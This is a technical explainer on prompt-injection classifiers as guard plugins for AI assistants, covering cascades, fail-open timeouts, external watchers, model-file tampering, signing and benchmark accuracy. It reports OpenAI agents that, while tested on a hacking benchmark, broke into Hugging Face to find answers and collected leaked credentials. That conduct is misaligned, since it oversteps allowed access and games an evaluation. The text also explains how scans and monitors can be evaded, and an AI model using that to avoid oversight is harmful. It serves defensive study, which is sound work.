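A model with a larger window needs fewer passes. The default classifier in *Agent Guard Plugins* accepts 8,192 tokens, so it could read the page in one pass. But its developer trained it on texts of up to 1,024 tokens, so its accuracy on longer texts needs a separate test. The 18-millisecond figure also doesn't show how fast it would read the page, because the developer doesn't give the length of the test texts.

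Scanning less text takes the least compute, and some plugins do this by default without making it obvious. openclaw-defender scans at most 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 tokens at the common estimate of four characters per token for English. It would leave more than a third of the page unscanned.

### Cascades

In a cascade, the result of a fast check determines whether a slower one runs. If the first check takes c₁, the second takes c₂, and a share p of inputs goes on to the second, the average time per input is c₁ + p·c₂. For example, if a classifier takes 20 milliseconds, a language model takes 300 milliseconds, and 5% of inputs reach the language model, the average is 35 milliseconds.

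The second check doesn't run on texts that the first confidently clears, so if the first clears 20% of attacks, the cascade can catch at most 80%, even if the second check is perfect.

openclaw-defender has three stages. Twenty keyword and pattern rules run in under a millisecond, the classifier comes next, and a language model judges unclear cases. According to the documentation on Socket, the plugin calls the language model only when confidence is between 0.5 and 0.7, while the sample configuration sets the classifier's threshold at 0.8. If both apply to the classifier's score, a text that scores 0.75 is too low to flag and too high for a second opinion. The settings file describes the 0.7 differently, as the confidence that the language model itself needs to confirm an attack, so the gap may exist only in the documentation. An operator would have to test it.

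Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Send a SCOUT First*, tried to fix the weakness of cascades by choosing the detectors separately for each input. Their system, SCOUT, has seven fast detectors, including keyword rules and a DeBERTa classifier, and one slow judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before deployment, they ran every detector on 400 reference prompts and recorded its verdicts, errors and times. For each new input, SCOUT then does the following:

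1. It retrieves the ten reference prompts that most resemble the input in the structure of the possible attack, whatever their topic.
2. A language model with 4 billion parameters reads the detectors' records on those prompts. It predicts which detectors will be right about the new input and how long each will take.
3. The fast detectors that it expects to be right run in parallel and vote. With yᵢ = 1 for an attack verdict and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ for the weight of detector i, the result is v = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ.
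4. If the larger of v and 1 − v is at least τ, a setting that the operator chooses, SCOUT accepts the vote. Otherwise it calls the judge, provided that it expects the judge to be right.
5. If it expects none of the fast detectors to be right, it goes straight to the judge.

Zhang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 255 attacks and 195 harmless inputs:

| System | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs blocked | Total time |
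|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on every input | 11.8% | 2.1% | 656 s |
| Majority vote of the fast detectors | 25.1% | 28.2% | 26 s |
| Cascade without the predictor | 9.0% | 6.7% | 463 s |
| SCOUT, τ = 0.55 | 10.6% | 20.5% | 87 s |
| SCOUT, τ = 0.875 | 6.3% | 7.2% | 395 s |

At τ = 0.875, SCOUT missed about half as many attacks as GPT-4o alone and took 40% less time, but it blocked more than three times as many harmless inputs. More than half of the test inputs are attacks, so this tradeoff looks better in the test than it would in ordinary use. At these rates, if an assistant read 2,000 inputs and 20 were attacks, SCOUT would miss about one fewer attack than GPT-4o and block about 100 more harmless inputs.

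Compared with the plain cascade, the predictor, which is the new part, accounts for only about seven of the 255 attacks. A maintainer could get much of the benefit from a simple cascade with a good judge, without running a 4-billion-parameter model on every input.

Zhang and colleagues then ran SCOUT on three outside benchmarks with two judges. SCOUT was faster in all six combinations and missed fewer attacks in five. In the sixth, on IHEval, a benchmark of conflicting instructions, GPT-4o alone missed 0.8% of attacks and SCOUT missed 13.8%. All the tests were in English, and none included an attacker who tried to mislead the step that chooses the detectors.

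SCOUT is also slow for a plugin that scans every tool result. At the recommended setting it averaged 0.9 seconds per input on a data-centre graphics card, or about 26 seconds for a task with 30 results.

### Timeouts, failing open and failing closed

Sometimes the classifier returns no valid result because the server is down, the model file is missing or the text takes too long to process. The plugin then either lets the input through (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed).

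OpenClaw's default response to a failed handler depends on the hook. If a handler at `before_agent_run` or `before_tool_call` throws an error or takes more than 15 seconds, OpenClaw blocks the run or the tool call. If a handler at `message_sending` throws the same error, OpenClaw logs it and sends the message. A plugin that uses both `before_tool_call` and `message_sending` therefore fails closed on tool calls and open on final answers, unless its maintainer handles errors separately. Operators can set the time limit to any value up to ten minutes.

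OpenClaw's rule covers only failures that reach OpenClaw. If a plugin catches its own error and returns no decision, OpenClaw treats that as no objection. *Agent Guard Plugins* allows the tool call when Python is missing, the model won't load or the scan times out, even at a hook where OpenClaw would block the call if the error reached it. Citadel Guard blocks by default when its scanner is unavailable, and operators can reverse this with one setting.

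In Claude Code, whether a hook blocks an action depends on the exit code its program returns. Anthropic's example script returns 2 to block an edit to a protected file. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, an exit code of 1 blocks nothing. Programs conventionally return 1 after an error, as a Python script normally does when it crashes. A maintainer who tests only successful scans could therefore ship a classifier that blocks attacks when it runs correctly but lets them through whenever it crashes.

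Failing closed, which means blocking whenever the classifier fails, is safer but can make an assistant unreliable. If the classifier fails independently on 0.5% of scans and a task needs 30 scans, about 14% of tasks (1 − 0.995³⁰) are blocked at least once because the classifier failed. Operators who see this every day may remove the plugin.

Failing open leaves only one scan in 200 missing, which would do comparatively little harm if the failures were random. But long documents fail more often than short ones. A document of 100,000 tokens needs 261 windows, which take 5.2 seconds at 20 milliseconds each, longer than Citadel's and openclaw-defender's timeouts. If the plugin fails open, the assistant reads the whole document unscanned, so an attacker can avoid the scan by making the document long enough.

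A sensible compromise when the classifier returns no result is to block actions that send data, spend money or delete files, and to withhold unscanned pages only in tasks where the assistant can take such actions. The plugin can also ask the user for approval. OpenClaw now always denies a tool call if nobody answers the request, but in April 2026 it still let the plugin allow the call.

### Moving the monitor outside the assistant

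A plugin inside the assistant has another weakness. The assistant can often change its own settings, so an attacker who takes control of it may be able to switch the plugin off. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawKeeper*, propose three layers of protection for OpenClaw:

- Skills are written security rules that the assistant reads along with its other instructions. They are easy to install and change, but they work only if the model follows them.
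- Plugins run as code inside OpenClaw. They check settings, keep logs and search for known dangerous patterns, whatever the model decides. A prompt classifier would fit in this layer.
- A watcher is a second OpenClaw assistant that does no tasks of its own. Plugins in the first assistant send it the conversation and the tool calls, and it can signal the first assistant to stop and ask the user.

Running the classifier on the same machine as the assistant keeps the data private but takes about as much computing power as running a second assistant. A single classifier on a remote server can monitor many assistants, but they must send it their conversations.

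ClawKeeper argues that an attacker can't remove the watcher by giving instructions to the assistant it supervises. This is true of the watcher itself, but it receives its information from plugins in that assistant and depends on the assistant to stop when told. An attacker who disabled those plugins would leave the watcher running without information, although it could treat the missing data as a warning.

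Liu and colleagues tested ClawKeeper on 20 attacks in each of seven categories, including prompt injection, leaked credentials and malicious skills. Two people judged each result. ClawKeeper stopped 85% to 90% of the attacks in every category. For prompt injection, it stopped 18 of 20, compared with 13 for the best competing tool.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem. Getting 18 successes in 20 cases is compatible with a true success rate of about 70% to 97%. The main comparison tests the complete system, so it doesn't show how much the watcher adds to the plugins and skills. All 140 cases were attacks, so a system that interrupted the user at every step could also score well, and the evaluation doesn't measure how often ClawKeeper would get in the way of ordinary work.

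### A common interface

A maintainer who wants to try several classifiers has to deal with different labels, output formats and loading code. any-guardrail, a Python library from Mozilla.ai, puts them behind one function, `validate()`. For PIGuard, the classifier that Li and colleagues developed, the function accepts a text or a list of texts and returns three things for each:

- `valid`, which is true if the text looks safe
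- `score`, the probability of an injection, so a higher number always means more risk
- `categories`, with the probability of each label

The maintainer no longer has to work out which label stands for an attack. The library also separates the classifier from the software that runs it, so the maintainer can move the classifier to other hardware without changing the rest of the plugin.

The common format doesn't make different classifiers' scores comparable, though. For PIGuard, `valid` amounts to a threshold of 0.5, so an operator who wants 0.85 must compare `score` with 0.85 instead. PIGuard's result also doesn't mark where in the text the attack is, so a plugin can't remove only the bad sentence from a page.

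The operator and the maintainer still have to choose the hook, the text to scan, the time limit and what happens when the classifier flags text or fails with an error. They also have to decide whether to trust the model's repository. By default, any-guardrail loads PIGuard with a setting that runs Python code from the repository on the operator's machine.

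## How can users check that nothing has been tampered with?

Between the publisher's machine and the running plugin, an attacker has several chances to change or replace a prompt classifier:

1. On the publisher's machine, the attacker could alter the training data or the weights before the upload.
2. With the password or a write token for the publisher's hub account, the attacker could replace the files under the publisher's own name. (A write token is a string of characters that lets a program upload files without the password.)
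3. The attacker could open a repository with a similar name, or register an account name that its owner has given up.
4. In the repository, a change to the weights, tokenizer, label map or threshold would change the classifier's verdicts. A change to Python code shipped with the model would change what runs on the user's computer.
5. A mirror or a company's download cache could supply the wrong file under the right name.
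6. The plugin package, or a package it depends on, could contain malicious code even if the classifier is genuine.

Some of these changes would let the attacker run programs on the operator's machine. Others would only make the classifier miss attacks, which is harder to notice because the plugin keeps working.

### Files that run code when a plugin loads them

PyTorch traditionally saves weights with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, some of which call functions named in the file. These calls normally rebuild arrays of weights, but an attacker can use them to start any program as soon as the user loads the file. Since version 2.6, PyTorch by default loads only plain weights and a short list of approved types, but a plugin can use an older version or switch the protection off. Scanners help, but they can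 miss malicious files. In a case that researchers named nullifAI, PickleScan, a scanner for dangerous pickle instructions, failed to flag malicious models that attackers had uploaded to Hugging Face.

A safetensors file contains no code for the loading program to run. Its header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is numbers, which the program copies into memory. ONNX files normally can't start programs either, although a model with custom operations needs separate code that can.

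A safetensors file can be valid and safe to load but still contain the wrong numbers. The classification layer usually adds a constant, called a bias, to each label's output. If someone lowers the attack label's bias by 4, a text that used to score 0.95 scores 0.26, and a plugin with a threshold of 0.5 lets it through. An obvious attack that used to score 0.999 still scores 0.95, so a start-up test that uses only one such attack would pass.

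The format also protects only the weights. A repository can include Python scripts alongside them, and a plugin may run those scripts automatically, as any-guardrail does by default when it loads PIGuard. Sometimes the attacker asks the user to run the scripts.

### Look-alike and reused names

In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. It imitated openai/privacy-filter, a model that OpenAI released in April to find and remove personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added an instruction to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency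 wallets. The function that fetched it had a name suggesting that it verified checksums.

The hub showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes for the repository in under 18 hours, figures that HiddenLayer considers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns of automatically generated names. Six repositories under another account had contained a nearly identical script since 24 April, almost two weeks before HiddenLayer found the imitation. Hugging Face confirmed that the imitation broke its terms of service and removed it.

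The script took its commands from an outside web page, so the attacker could change what it did without editing the repository. Neither a scan of the repository nor a checksum of its files would have covered those commands.

An account with the right name may not belong to the publisher that users expect. A researcher once registered an organisation account on Hugging Face under a company's name, and the company's employees joined it, believing it was official. If a publisher deletes an account and the hub lets someone else register the name, any plugin that loads the classifier by name will download the new owner's files, unless the maintainer has pinned a revision.

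Malicious copies of prompt classifiers are hard to spot. Users are accustomed to finding Meta's gated models re-uploaded under unfamiliar accounts, and a malicious copy's page can look identical to an honest one's.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An attacker who breaks into the hub itself could alter the genuine files instead of uploading a look-alike. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's production systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing them with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and they had gone to Hugging Face to look for the answers.

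The agents got in through a malicious dataset that caused Hugging Face's processing system to run their code. Pickle files have the same kind of weakness, in that a program that should only read data can run instructions hidden in it.

Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps that users host on the site). It made a stronger claim about its own container images and published packages, which it had "verified clean". According to a later, fuller account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to hold material for ExploitGym and a related benchmark. No other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected, though the agents also read some operational records of search queries.

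According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents gained full control of at least one production machine, downloaded four private code repositories and changed a private source repository. That change never reached a release or a production system. The two companies' accounts therefore support the conclusion that the agents did not alter public models, but they don't show that the agents couldn't have done so. For this reason, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary on the reports, treats access, modification and publication as separate questions.

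The same report gives evidence of two other weak points. During the incident, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them to replace a classifier, but anyone who found a publisher's leaked credentials like these could do so without breaking into the hub. Agents also made a software cache inside OpenAI store an image they controlled under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran the substitute.

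Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. It had dealt with stolen secrets before, when it detected unauthorised access to the secrets that users stored in Spaces (Gülen, 2024, *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*).

### Checksums

A checksum is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, the usual method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different checksum, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same checksum. An operator who had recorded a classifier's checksum in June 2026 could have downloaded the same version in August and checked whether its checksum matched, without relying on anyone's account of the break-in.

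Checksums can also help users check re-uploads. Someone with access to Meta's gated repository could compare the checksum of Meta's weights file for the smaller Prompt Guard 2 with that of hipocap's copy. If the checksums match, the files are identical. A mismatch wouldn't prove tampering, because saving the same weights again can change the file.

According to SecureLayer7's *promptpurify model card*, the security company distributes PROMPTPurify, a 14-megabyte injection detector in ONNX format, through GitHub and Hugging Face. It also supplies a file of SHA-256 checksums and signs the release archive. Users can check the model files against the checksums with a one-line command given in the card.

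That command reliably detects a damaged download, but how well it protects against an attacker depends on where the user got the list of checksums. Someone who took over SecureLayer7's Hugging Face account could replace both the model and its checksums, and the command would report that everything matched. Getting the model from Hugging Face and the list from GitHub is safer, because the attacker would have to change files on both sites. An attacker who controls the computer from which SecureLayer7 uploads to both sites could still do that.

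### Signatures

The publisher signs the file's checksum with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify this digital signature. A valid signature shows that whoever holds the private key signed the file, so replacing the checksum list doesn't help an attacker who lacks that key.

Publishers can lose keys or leak them, so SecureLayer7 uses "keyless" signing from Sigstore, an open-source signing project. It works like this:

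1. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that connects this identity to a new key for a few minutes.
3. The signing tool signs the file's checksum and discards the private key.
4. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log, where outsiders can detect later changes.
5. The user verifies the signature and checks that the certificate names the expected identity.

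Users need to check who signed a model as well as whether the signature is valid, because an attacker can also log in to Sigstore and produce a valid signature under another name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announces version 1.0 of a tool for signing models, gives a verification command that requires the signer's claimed identity and identity provider. SecureLayer7's model card mentions the signature but gives neither a command for verifying it nor the identity to expect. Users have to find that identity elsewhere, preferably in a place that an attacker with access to the card couldn't also edit.

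The signature also covers the release archive, but many users will download separate files from the hub. They can check these files by first verifying the archive's signature and then comparing the files' checksums with those in the archive.

Signing only the weights would leave a gap, because genuine weights with an altered label map can still produce wrong verdicts. The Open Source Security Foundation, OpenSSF, has a format that covers the whole repository. The publisher makes a list, called a manifest, of every file and its checksum:

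M = { (name₁, SHA-256(file₁)), …, (nameₙ, SHA-256(fileₙ)) }

The publisher signs a manifest that lists each file's checksum. If someone changes the tokenizer, its checksum no longer matches the manifest. If they edit the manifest to hide this, the signature no longer matches. For a prompt classifier, the manifest should also cover the calibration and threshold files.

The signature is a separate file, so a publisher can upload it to any hub, whether or not the hub checks it. Hub support would mainly help users who never run the verification command. OpenSSF recommends checking signatures when a publisher uploads a model, when a developer puts it into an application and when someone uses it to make another model. Adoption of signing is uneven. HiddenLayer reports that NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, and that Google was building a prototype for the model hub Kaggle,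 which OpenSSF presents as an example for other hosts. The signing tool, *model-signing*, has since reached version 1.1.1. PROMPTPurify's Hugging Face page shows no result of a signature check, so its users must do the checking themselves.

A signature can't reveal tampering that happened before the publisher signed. Google (2025) says its guarantee holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. If an attacker had added mislabelled examples to the training data, the publisher would sign the resulting classifier without knowing it. SecureLayer7 trained PROMPTPurify on its own unpublished text collections, so outsiders can't check them for such examples.

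Converting a model also prevents users from checking it against the original publisher's signature. HikmaAI's 8-bit copy of Protect AI's model, for example, is a different file, so a signature from Protect AI would not cover it. HikmaAI could sign the copy, but this would show only that HikmaAI released it, not that it behaves like the original.

### Signed build records

A build record lists the source revision, the build program and its inputs used to produce a file, along with the file's checksum. If a build service signs the record, users can check that a plugin package came from the public source code and not from a modified copy on the maintainer's laptop. This is useful for plugins because the published package can differ from the code that reviewers read.

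If the publisher trains a classifier privately and uses the build service only to package the finished weights, the build service's record would show where the package came from but not where the weights did. A record of the training run would need to identify the datasets by checksum, and outsiders would need access to those datasets to repeat the training. Even then, differences in hardware and random settings could produce slightly different weights.

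| Check | What it establishes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors format | Loading the weights runs no code from the file | Wrong weights, or malicious scripts beside them |
| Checksum from the same page as the model | The download matches that page's list | An attacker has changed both |
| Checksum recorded earlier or elsewhere | The file is the same as the earlier or separate copy | That copy was already bad |
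| Signature with the expected identity | Someone in control of that identity signed these exact files | A stolen account, poisoned training data or poor accuracy |
| Signed build record | The build service reports making the file from the stated inputs | Malicious source code or training data |

### Guard plugins and skills

A genuine classifier offers little protection if the plugin that runs it is malicious. A guard plugin reads everything the assistant reads, often with the same access to files and accounts. A malicious one could send private text to an attacker while reporting that every page is harmless.

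How the plugin gets its classifier affects what an operator has to check. If the classifier comes inside the package, as StackOne's does, one checksum or signature can cover both. If the plugin downloads the model later, as *Agent Guard Plugins* does, a check of the package would not cover the model. Both designs also rely on other packages, such as the program that runs the ONNX model. A maintainer can record the exact version and checksum of each in a lock file, so an installation stops if the registry supplies something different.

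Assistants also load skills, which contain written instructions and sometimes scripts. By May 2026, researchers had reported about 341 malicious entries on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. A skill that promises protection against prompt injection could itself deliver malicious instructions.

Skills are difficult to screen because they are supposed to tell the assistant what to do. In *ClawGuard*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on several collections of attacks. Without an added defence, the models resisted at least 92.78% of attacks hidden in web pages and local content, but on average only 56.67% of attacks hidden in skills. A malicious instruction that would stand out in a hotel review may look legitimate among the other instructions in a skill, so a prompt classifier is probably a poor tool for screening skills.

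ClawGuard uses a language model to inspect each skill before it first runs. It stores the verdict and repeats the inspection if the skill's content changes, so an attacker who gets a harmless version approved can't replace it without another inspection. The complete system raised resistance to attacks in skills to 86.67%, but it also applies rules to tool calls and asks users for approval, so this result doesn't show how well the inspection works alone. Like a checksum, an inspection of a skill's content can't cover commands that a script downloads later.

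Another approach is to refuse plugins that lack a trusted signature. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026) reports that OpenClaw installs plugins through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, without enforcing signature checks. The paper presents enclawed, a separately developed version of OpenClaw that requires each plugin to have a signed manifest declaring its capabilities, such as reading files, calling tools, using the network or making payments. Plugins that can use the network face an additional check, and a separate component controls outgoing connections.

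An operator can read the manifest and question any permission the plugin doesn't appear to need. For example, a guard that runs its classifier locally needs to read text, but once installed it has little reason to use the network. The signature shows who declared the permissions, but a dishonest developer can sign a false manifest, so the runtime still has to enforce them.

enclawed also compares what plugins and tools did with what its log records. Let D be the collection of real changes and S the collection of successful actions in the log, both counted by capability and target. The check passes only if D = S. If the assistant sends two messages to a channel and the log contains one, enclawed reports a mismatch. But copying private data without changing anything leaves D and S equal, and Metere excludes such theft from the check's scope. For a guard plugin, that is one of the main risks,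 so the control on outgoing connections would have to stop it.

Metere reports that enclawed classified all 1,600 test messages correctly while OpenClaw detected none of the mismatches. This is weak evidence about malicious plugins because Metere tested his own product on failures it was designed to detect, and OpenClaw had no component that could report them. The threat model also excludes attackers who have compromised the host process, where a plugin runs once the gate has admitted it.

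Operators of ordinary OpenClaw can limit the damage from a tampered classifier by running it as a separate program with no network access or credentials. The program only receives text and returns a score, so malicious code shipped with the model would have few ways to steal data. The plugin code that passes text to it still runs inside the assistant, but that code can be short enough to read in full before installing.

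## How well do released classifiers work on what assistants read?

Assistants spend much of their time reading tool outputs, such as calendar entries, database records and one-line confirmations, but most publishers test their classifiers on typed prompts. Liu's comparison of fifteen released classifiers is the most direct evidence of what happens when a plugin runs them on tool outputs. The share of ordinary tasks they would stop ranged from almost none to most, and a classifier's success against one set of attacks poorly predicted its success against another.

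### Fifteen classifiers on tool outputs

Liu used two benchmarks that simulate an assistant's work. In AgentDojo, the assistant handles email, travel, banking and team chat. In τ-bench, it does customer service for a shop and an airline. Both benchmarks include the correct tool calls for each task, so Liu could run the calls without a language model and record what the tools returned. Nobody had planted attacks in the data, so every output was harmless. The runs produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

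Liu then placed published attack texts in the simulated data and ran the same calls again. Liu counted an output as containing an attack if it differed from its clean version. Liu had first tried searching for the attack text, but AgentDojo reformats long passages, so the search labelled every output with one common type of attack as harmless. τ-bench has no built-in attacks, so Liu put attacks in product names, which a marketplace seller could write. The third test was BIPIA, an older benchmark with attacks in emails, tables and programming answers.

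The table shows results for ten of the fifteen classifiers. The false-positive columns use each classifier's default threshold of 0.5. For the last three columns, Liu set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of the harmless texts in that test.

| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Harmless τ-bench outputs flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
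|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, first model | 3.5% | 12.4% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| Protect AI, second model | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
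| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Protect AI's second model flagged 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs but only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, so a test on ordinary prose would have made it look safe to install. Liu counts a task as stopped if the classifier flags any of its outputs, and an AgentDojo task has about 3.5 outputs. If the errors were independent, 71% of tasks would stop (1 − 0.699^3.5), close to the 69.1% that Liu measured. The second model had narrowly beaten the first in Protect AI's own test, but it flagged almost nine times as many harmless AgentDojo outputs.

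The format of the text causes many of these errors. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of excerpts from software documentation, and 5.6% after Liu removed the markup. When Liu stripped the field names from AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught slightly more attacks at its default threshold. Sheltron flagged 85.6% of harmless τ-bench outputs when its source token was "other" and 4.4% when it was "tool result". A maintainer can make such changes for free, but they don't make a weak classifier effective. At the 1% setting, PIGuard without the field names still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo attacks.

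False-positive rates did carry over from one environment to the other. Liu measured this with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that has nothing to do with τ-bench:

Kendall's τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation between classifiers' false alarm rates on AgentDojo and τ-bench was 0.67, so in about five of every six pairs, the classifier with fewer false alarms in one environment also had fewer in the other. For attacks caught, the correlation was 0.28. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo it was 0.01, so knowing which of two classifiers did better on BIPIA was no better than chance for predicting which did better on AgentDojo. Protect AI's second model had an AUC of 0.32 on BIPIA, worse than random scoring, so it tended to score texts with attacks lower than clean ones.

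The aim of an attack also affects whether a classifier catches it. Some BIPIA attacks ask the assistant to do an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the first Prompt Guard 39%, and no other approach more than 20%. Sheltron caught 87% of the attacks that change how the assistant answers the user's own question, but only 16% of one group of code attacks. A general-purpose model that Liu prompted as a judge caught 61% of those code attacks but only 1% of the attacks that change the answer. Liu asked the judge about unwanted actions, which may explain the 1%.

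The large differences are more reliable than the exact percentages. Liu chose each 1% threshold using the same harmless texts as the test, which an operator can't do in advance. The main AgentDojo test had 585 harmless outputs, so about six of them determined the threshold. The other judge's detection rate was 55%, but its 95% interval ran from 27% to 75% because a few harmless outputs scored high. Real web pages and long documents are also messier than simulated records.

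### What the classifiers had seen in training

PIGuard's training data helps explain why it scored 95.1% on BIPIA but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Liu searched the data, which PIGuard's developers had published, and found 1,116 labelled BIPIA inputs and 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half. The data contains none of the attacks in the test half, which Liu used for the main result. But BIPIA's makers wrote both halves, and the attacks go into the same kinds of emails and tables, so the test measured PIGuard on familiar material.

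PIGuard was trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine. Training on an attack's wording apparently didn't help when the text around it was new. Nine unseen attacks are a small sample, but a large benefit should still have shown up.

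Horizon-Labs did best in both simulated environments. Its training set includes documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in those parts of the set. The search could find only exact copies, so it might have missed paraphrases. Still, the result suggests that a maintainer should look for a classifier trained on text in the form the assistant reads.

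A classifier's performance can fall quickly as the text becomes less familiar, as it did with Meta's first Prompt Guard. In Meta's tests on new texts from the training datasets, it caught 99.5% of injections and flagged 0.8% of harmless texts. It caught 71.4% of unfamiliar documents with hidden instructions, at a false-positive rate of 1.0%. Meta warned that its numbers wouldn't match real traffic. In Liu's tests at the same false-positive rate, Prompt Guard caught 9.5% of injections on AgentDojo and 2.9% on τ-bench.

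### Leaving out a whole dataset

Publishers usually mix examples from many datasets and set some aside for testing. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the mixture into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth and repeat until they have tested on every part. Each test example then closely resembles some training examples, because the training set includes other texts from the same dataset.

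In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher holds out each dataset in turn, trains the classifier on all the others, and tests it only on the one held out. This keeps examples from the same dataset from appearing in both training and testing. orel12 used this kind of test when it found a steep drop in performance for a small text classifier.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports results on 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts. The AUC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when the tested dataset was left out of training. This means the chance that a random harmless text scored higher than a random attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

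Some of the datasets contain only attacks and others only harmless text, so a classifier can get the right answer by recognising the source. Fomin trained a separate model to identify the source dataset, and it was right for 89.1% of texts. This can affect assistants that read email. The false-positive rate on emails from the company Enron was 0.8% when the training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it didn't, although the two tests used different samples.

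These results are for probes, not for the classifiers that people download from a hub. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Fomin's main probes used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. An operator whose assistant uses a closed model can't read that model's activations, but could run the same text through a separate open model and probe that instead. The gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points of AUC across the four models that Fomin compared, and seven standard remedies barely reduced it.

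Attention Tracker, another method that looks inside the model, had similar trouble. It measures how much of the model's attention moves from the user's request to the outside text, and its developers reported that it works on new datasets without retraining. But Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found that it did little better than chance on AgentDojo with most models. They used only 51 samples from AgentDojo, though the result fits Liu's finding that long, structured tool outputs are hard for detectors built on short prompts.

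Fomin also ran three released text classifiers on the collection:

| Classifier | Indirect injections caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, larger or smaller not stated | 37.3% | 48.5% | 0.4% |
| Protect AI, second model | 8.0% | 73.6% | 4.2% |
| deepset | over 99.9% | 96.6% | 82.4% |

deepset's classifier caught nearly every attack because it flagged nearly everything. Fomin's probe caught 66.7% of the indirect injections, but at a false-positive rate of 6.8%, far above Prompt Guard 2's. This was not a leave-one-dataset-out test of the released classifiers, since Fomin ran them as published and their makers may have trained on some of the same datasets.

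Fomin left Prompt Guard 2 out of the test on attacks in tool responses because the classifier can't take tool descriptions as input. But a plugin can give it just the tool's output. When Liu did this, the classifier's two sizes caught 58% to 69% of attacks.

### Over-defence

A programmer may ask an assistant, "Can I ignore this warning?" Protect AI's second model flagged a question like this as an injection because of the word "ignore". Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, call such errors over-defence, the tendency to flag harmless sentences that contain words common in attacks. (This is Xiaogeng Liu, not Zhuowen Liu, who compared the fifteen classifiers.)

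To measure how often classifiers flag harmless text, Li and Liu made NotInject, a set of 339 harmless texts. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in attacks than in ordinary prompts. A language model and three people then removed irrelevant words, leaving 113. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences with one, two or three of these words each. All four open classifiers that Li and Liu tested flagged more than 40% of the sentences, which put their accuracy below 60%. Li and Liu compare this with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy on NotInject means little without a test on attacks, because a program that never flagged anything would score 100%.

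They also proposed a remedy, "Mitigating Over-defense for Free", and used it to train the classifier that they later renamed PIGuard:

1. Train the classifier on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 attacks.
2. Give it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any that it flags reveals a bias.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts with random combinations of the flagged tokens.
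4. Add these texts to the training data and train the classifier again.

PIGuard averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary harmless texts and NotInject, well ahead of the other open classifiers. Its training doesn't use NotInject, but GPT-4o-mini wrote both the training sentences and the NotInject sentences from the same instructions, so NotInject is an easier test for PIGuard than for its competitors.

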